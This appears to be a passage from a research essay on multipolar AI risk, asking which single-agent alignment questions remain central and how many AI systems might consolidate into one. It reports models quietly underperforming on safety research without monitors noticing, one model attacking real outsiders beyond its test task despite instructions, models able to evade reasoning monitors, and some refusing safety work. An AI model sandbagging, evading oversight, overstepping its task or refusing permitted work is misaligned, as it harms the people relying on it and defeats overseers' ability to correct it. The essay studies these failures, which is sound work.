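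Running the programs alone would mostly confirm what the payoffs already guarantee, that firms will drop their checks if each follows its own owners' interests. A more informative experiment would use language models that can talk to one another and to their owners, in a market where a contract is possible but nobody has drafted one. If models that pass every check regularly propose a contract and get it signed, Christiano and Kosoy were right to expect aligned systems to find a way out. If the models pass every check and their owners still lose, that would be the first clear example of the problem Critch worries about.

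The hardest case on the list is an agent that could have proposed a contract but didn't. The researchers would have to decide before the first run whether that agent has failed its owner, because otherwise each side could claim that the result supported its view.

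## Which questions about a single powerful agent lose their point, and which remain?

Some of the older research on single agents is still needed, because even an experiment on a whole market raises a question about one system, namely whether an agent has failed its owner. How much is needed depends on which questions are central, meaning that their answers would change the chance of the harm, and which are moot. In the table below, "new form" means that the original question is moot but a related question about a group or an institution is central.

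The last two questions in the table are about a system's goals and its information. Training rewards a system's behaviour, so a system can learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. A system may also have information that it doesn't pass on to the people relying on it, for example that a plan is dangerous.

| Older question | AI services | Delegation | Agent-agnostic processes | Gradual disempowerment |
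|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains a decisive advantage, and what should they do with it? | New form | New form | Moot | Moot |
| What final values should a system have? | Moot | New form | Moot | New form |
| How can people contain one system? | New form | Central | Moot | Moot |
| How can people detect a treacherous turn? | New form | Central | Moot | New form |
| Will a system keep its goal as it changes? | Moot | New form | Moot | New form |
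| Will it accept correction and shutdown? | New form | New form | New form | New form |
| Did it learn the intended goal? | Central | Central | Moot | Central |
| Will it report what it knows? | Central | Central | Moot | Central |

Only 11 of the 32 verdicts are "moot", and seven of those are in the column for agent-agnostic processes. That threat model assumes that swapping the agents doesn't change the outcome, so improving one agent, which is a kind of swap, doesn't change it either. The delegation column has no "moot" verdicts because one of Critch and Krueger's four arrangements is one person instructing one system.

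### What competition makes irrelevant

Goal stability is the clearest example of a question that loses its point. In the ten-firm market, human checks dwindled even though no firm changed its policy, so a proof that every firm's software would keep its goal forever would have made no difference.

Drexler also concludes that goal stability and final values are less central for AI services, though for a different reason. Developers replace old versions with better ones, so nobody needs a system that rewrites itself, even though such systems become easier to build. But he warns that services "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling a general agent, and that they could help somebody build a dangerous one. If that happens, goal stability and final values become central again.

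Under delegation, the question shifts from the system to its surroundings. A system can become deadly without its goal changing, for example when a war destroys the resources that people were using to cope with the system's side effects.

Containment loses its point once ten thousand companies have bought copies of a system so they can use it. For services, it becomes the routine work of limiting the information and resources each component receives. But containment is still central when only one organisation has a system. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that researchers at the two companies have not found reliable ways to control these models in internal tests.

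### From one decision to many

The makers of a singleton get one chance to set its values. If several parties keep enough power to change a system's instructions, the system can have the wrong values for a while and still do limited damage.

Suppose a city writes down its priorities for an AI planning system, and each year 2 percent of the priorities that are still valid go out of date. After 30 years, 55 percent of the original list matches what residents want. If residents fully update the list every four years, at least 92 percent of it always matches.

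The task is then to keep revision possible, which raises questions that a final list would not: who may propose a change, and how should disagreements be settled? The system must also not steer the people revising it. A good list does not replace the ability to revise it, since the system in *The Veto Variable* had a good goal and could still gain by removing people's veto.

The treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates only while it is weak, is harder to detect when there are several systems, because a group can become strong enough to stop cooperating before any member does. If ten systems each control a tenth of a country's electricity, an overseer who watches for one of them to reach half will miss six that act together.

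In gradual disempowerment, the turning point comes when institutions stop needing people, and it involves no treachery. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even history's worst regimes relied on people, which left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that couldn't meet basic needs. AI could remove that check on institutions.

This can happen without anyone hiding anything, so searching an AI system's reasoning for deceit wouldn't reveal it. Researchers could instead study how institutions already treat people they need to different degrees, for example by comparing how a government responds to regions that fund it and to regions that depend on its spending.

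### Switching off something people depend on

Corrigibility changes form under all four framings. The original problem is a system that resists its operators, whereas here the system would obey, but its operators would lose too much by shutting it down.

Suppose AI systems take over a city's food deliveries. In the first year, the people who used to run the deliveries could still manage 80 percent of them if the systems stopped. As staff leave and nobody trains replacements, that figure falls by ten points a year. If the city needs half its deliveries to avoid hunger, it can safely switch the systems off in any of the first four years. In the fifth year, the off switch still works, but the city is afraid to use it because people could manage only 40 percent of deliveries.

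The safe period could be even shorter. Kulveit and colleagues expect *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which firms and workers stop paying for training in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. If this has already shrunk the city's fallback to 60 percent by the time the systems arrive, only the first two years are safe.

OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for its models (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). This work addresses the original problem, but it wouldn't help a hospital whose records, pharmacy and staff rota all depend on the model.

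One of Critch and Krueger's research directions pairs shutdown with *handoff*, which means passing a running task to a person or another system. Shutting down a whole industry's systems would require a handoff for every participant, in an order that never leaves one system waiting for another that has stopped. It would also require an agreement, since a firm that withdraws alone loses business to those that stay, so shutdown at this scale is partly a bargaining problem.

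### Systems still have to do roughly as they are told

Questions about learned goals and honest reporting remain central under three of the four framings because the proposed remedies depend on both. A task boundary restrains an AI service only if the service has learned to respect it, and a critic is useful only if it tries to find faults. Davidson's reply to gradual disempowerment works only if AI advisers warn their owners in time.

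Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for aligning individual systems are "not sufficient", but these methods can still be useful. If reliable systems cut the chance of disempowerment from 30 percent to 20 percent, they would be well worth having even though they wouldn't be sufficient.

Only a purely structural threat model can explain the harm without the remaining questions about a single agent, and even then those questions matter for preventing it. The contract between the two boards would stop their race to drop human checks, but it still needs systems that carry out the checks and report the results truthfully.

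Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can't yet take this for granted. In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was doing worse work on safety research without saying so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes the report at length. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. In most of the sessions that first worried staff, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

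OpenAI found no evidence that the model was following a strategy, and excessive caution is a simpler explanation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75 when the researchers excluded every run in which the model's reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

The motive hardly matters for a group of critics. In the earlier example, ten independent critics, each with a 20 percent chance of exposing a dishonest design, all missed it 11 percent of the time. If quiet underperformance weakened each critic in the same proportion as it weakened Astra, each would have a 12.5 percent chance of exposing the design, and all ten would miss it 26 percent of the time.

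In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring models' hacking skills when Anthropic's Mythos 5 took action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, all with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking.

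Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and gave the model more and more evidence that its target was a real outsider. As the evidence grew, the model more often correctly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it attacked just as often. When the researchers also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

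Christiano had asked why an automated chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to its board. A truthful answer isn't enough, because Mythos 5 might well have explained the danger correctly and then continued working as before.

Some evidence points the other way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four leading models, though some often refused to help. The newer Opus 5.5 produced no attacks in the replays of the July test, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra breaks restrictions less often overall than its predecessor but could evade monitors that read its reasoning if instructed to.

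These results fit the warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted by Bensinger, that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment", though they don't show a steady decline and none of them shows a system trying to take over.

### Would many systems stay many?

Threat models based on agent-agnostic processes and gradual disempowerment assume that nobody gains a decisive advantage, so the question of such an advantage is moot. If one power later absorbs the others, that question matters again, as do the questions of what that power wants and whether anyone can correct it.

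The change would also be hard to reverse, because a singleton can by definition prevent rivals from emerging. Suppose the chance of many powers becoming one is 2 percent a year. The cumulative chance is then 64 percent over 50 years and approaches certainty over a long enough time. If the yearly chance instead halves every decade, the cumulative chance is 32 percent after 50 years and levels off at about a third. A multipolar world is therefore likely to last only if the yearly risk of consolidation keeps falling, even if that risk is already low.

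Many powers could become one in three main ways. The leading power could use automated AI research to pull away from the others, the powers could merge by agreement, or one could conquer the rest.

### A lead that widens

Kokotajlo's example of a project with 300 secret ideas shows what the first route requires. Suppose the project and its rivals each find 100 ideas a year, so the secret ideas put the project three years ahead. The project then builds an AI researcher that finds ideas ten times as fast, and keeps them all secret. Its rivals get an equally good AI researcher some time later.

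| Rivals' delay in getting the AI researcher | Project's lead in ideas by then | Lead in time from then on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | About 4 months |
| 93 days | About 530 | About 6 months |
| 1 year | 1,200 | About 14 months |
| 3 years | 3,000 | 3 years |

To keep its original three-year lead, the project would have to deny its rivals the tool for three years.

The 93-day delay comes from Raschka (2026), who calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* how far Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, was behind the best proprietary models on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier put the average gap at three months.

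Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated in September that they were 4.4 months behind closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Mozilla measured the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. By its calculation, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but trends in AI rarely stay constant for that long.

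Three things make the leaders' position stronger than these figures suggest:

- The comparisons cover models that companies have released, so they leave out the more capable ones that OpenAI and Anthropic hold back.
- Downloading a model is much easier than running it. The configuration that Mozilla lists for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family, has at least 64 specialised chips.
- The same delay means more when progress is faster. At one doubling every 5.5 months, a model 93 days ahead can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. At one doubling a month, they would be about eight times as long.

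A singleton has to get ahead of its closest rival, and the gap between open and closed models is weak evidence of such a lead. At least two companies have powerful unreleased models, so none is clearly ahead of the others.

How they use those models could matter more than the present gap. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first publicly available model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). When a company sells a model that can speed up AI research, its rivals can use it too, which puts them near the top row of the table.

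Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (2026) reports that some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI would rather keep future frontier models for internal use. That would make misuse by customers harder, but it would also leave rivals further behind. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Other insiders want to stop training stronger models, which would avoid putting rivals further behind if all the leading developers stopped together.

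A lead of a few months doesn't look like enough for one AI developer to dominate the world, but it could become enough if that developer automated most of its research and kept the results to itself for years.

### Merger and conquest

A merger could start with developers that agree to share one system, or with AI systems that can inspect each other's code and combine their goals. The parties would save the resources they now use to compete. But as the earlier example of three laboratories shows, a merger can break up because two members may do better by leaving together. A merger also has to hold after one party learns that it has lost its bet about the future.

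Remedies for structural risk also lead back to questions about a single powerful agent. A fine for untested releases requires an enforcer strong enough to collect it from every company and state. That enforcer would already be partway to a singleton. Its designers would have to decide what it enforces, who can change its rules and how to stop it if it goes wrong, which are the old questions about values and corrigibility. An enforcer with authority only over AI releases would raise them in a milder form, but companies and states could also evade it more easily.

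People might also agree to put AI itself in charge. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) describes a growing debate about what to do with an aligned superintelligence. Mowshowitz, like many others, opposes handing the future over to it, but he thinks the pressure to do so will be very strong and that every known alternative looks worse in some way. Although power is still divided, people in this debate are already asking how to use a decisive advantage.

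Whether conquest is worth attempting depends on what happens if the attack fails. Suppose a state values the present arrangement at 30, victory at 100, and a failed attack followed by nuclear retaliation at −200. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 77 percent. If AI can find the other side's missiles and submarines, so that a failed attack is valued at −20 instead, the required chance of success falls to 42 percent.

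Conquest seems the least likely of the three at present, because being a few months ahead in software doesn't remove another country's ability to strike back. Merger would probably be slow and visible, which would give people time to influence its terms. The first route is the hardest to judge from outside, since the relevant models and research are secret.

### If every system is misaligned

On one view, the number of systems hardly matters. Suppose five powerful systems all have goals that leave people out. Whether they fight or bargain, they divide the world among themselves. Yudkowsky expected very capable systems to cooperate and exclude people. A multipolar start would then change how much each system gets, but people would still get nothing.

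This argument is strongest if the systems share their flaws. Suppose each of the five has a 20 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 0.03 percent, so people would almost always have at least one ally. If all five come from similar training and fail together, the chance is 20 percent, the same as for one system.

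The July incident is a warning that competition between developers does not always make their models behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their test on seven models, including Mythos 5. Six of the seven, from two competing companies, often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people.

If the five systems' flaws are independent, the chance that at least one system is dangerous is 67 percent. Five systems are worse than one if a single bad system can release a pathogen, but they may be better if the others can stop it. A multipolar start therefore helps mainly against dangers that a majority can contain.

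Misaligned systems may also disagree enough that people can play them off against one another, as small countries sometimes do with large ones. But small countries have territory, votes or goods to offer. The longer people wait, the less they may have that the systems need, and a war between the systems could kill everyone anyway.

### If alignment comes first

Even if every AI system does what its owner wants, companies and states will still compete, each with a far more effective tool. Critch thinks this remaining problem is harder because no single customer will pay for a solution. A company gains from making its own system obedient, but most of the benefit of a treaty goes to others.

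Failures of single systems are also easier to notice. OpenAI learned of Astra's underperformance because researchers complained that their projects were stuck, and at least one project recovered when they switched to another model. If an economy depends on people slightly less each year, no one sees a particular project stall, and there is no second economy to compare it with.

Even if bargaining is the harder problem, aligned systems would still improve the odds of solving it. They could draft treaties, monitor them and warn leaders early. None of this works if the systems quietly do less than they could.

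Evidence from 2026 weakens one of Critch's premises. He expected companies to pay for alignment because they want systems that do what they ask. Companies are paying for it, but their systems still fail in ways that hurt the companies' own work. They also keep selling those systems to customers who compete with one another, so people may not get to solve alignment before they face the problems that arise when many systems interact.
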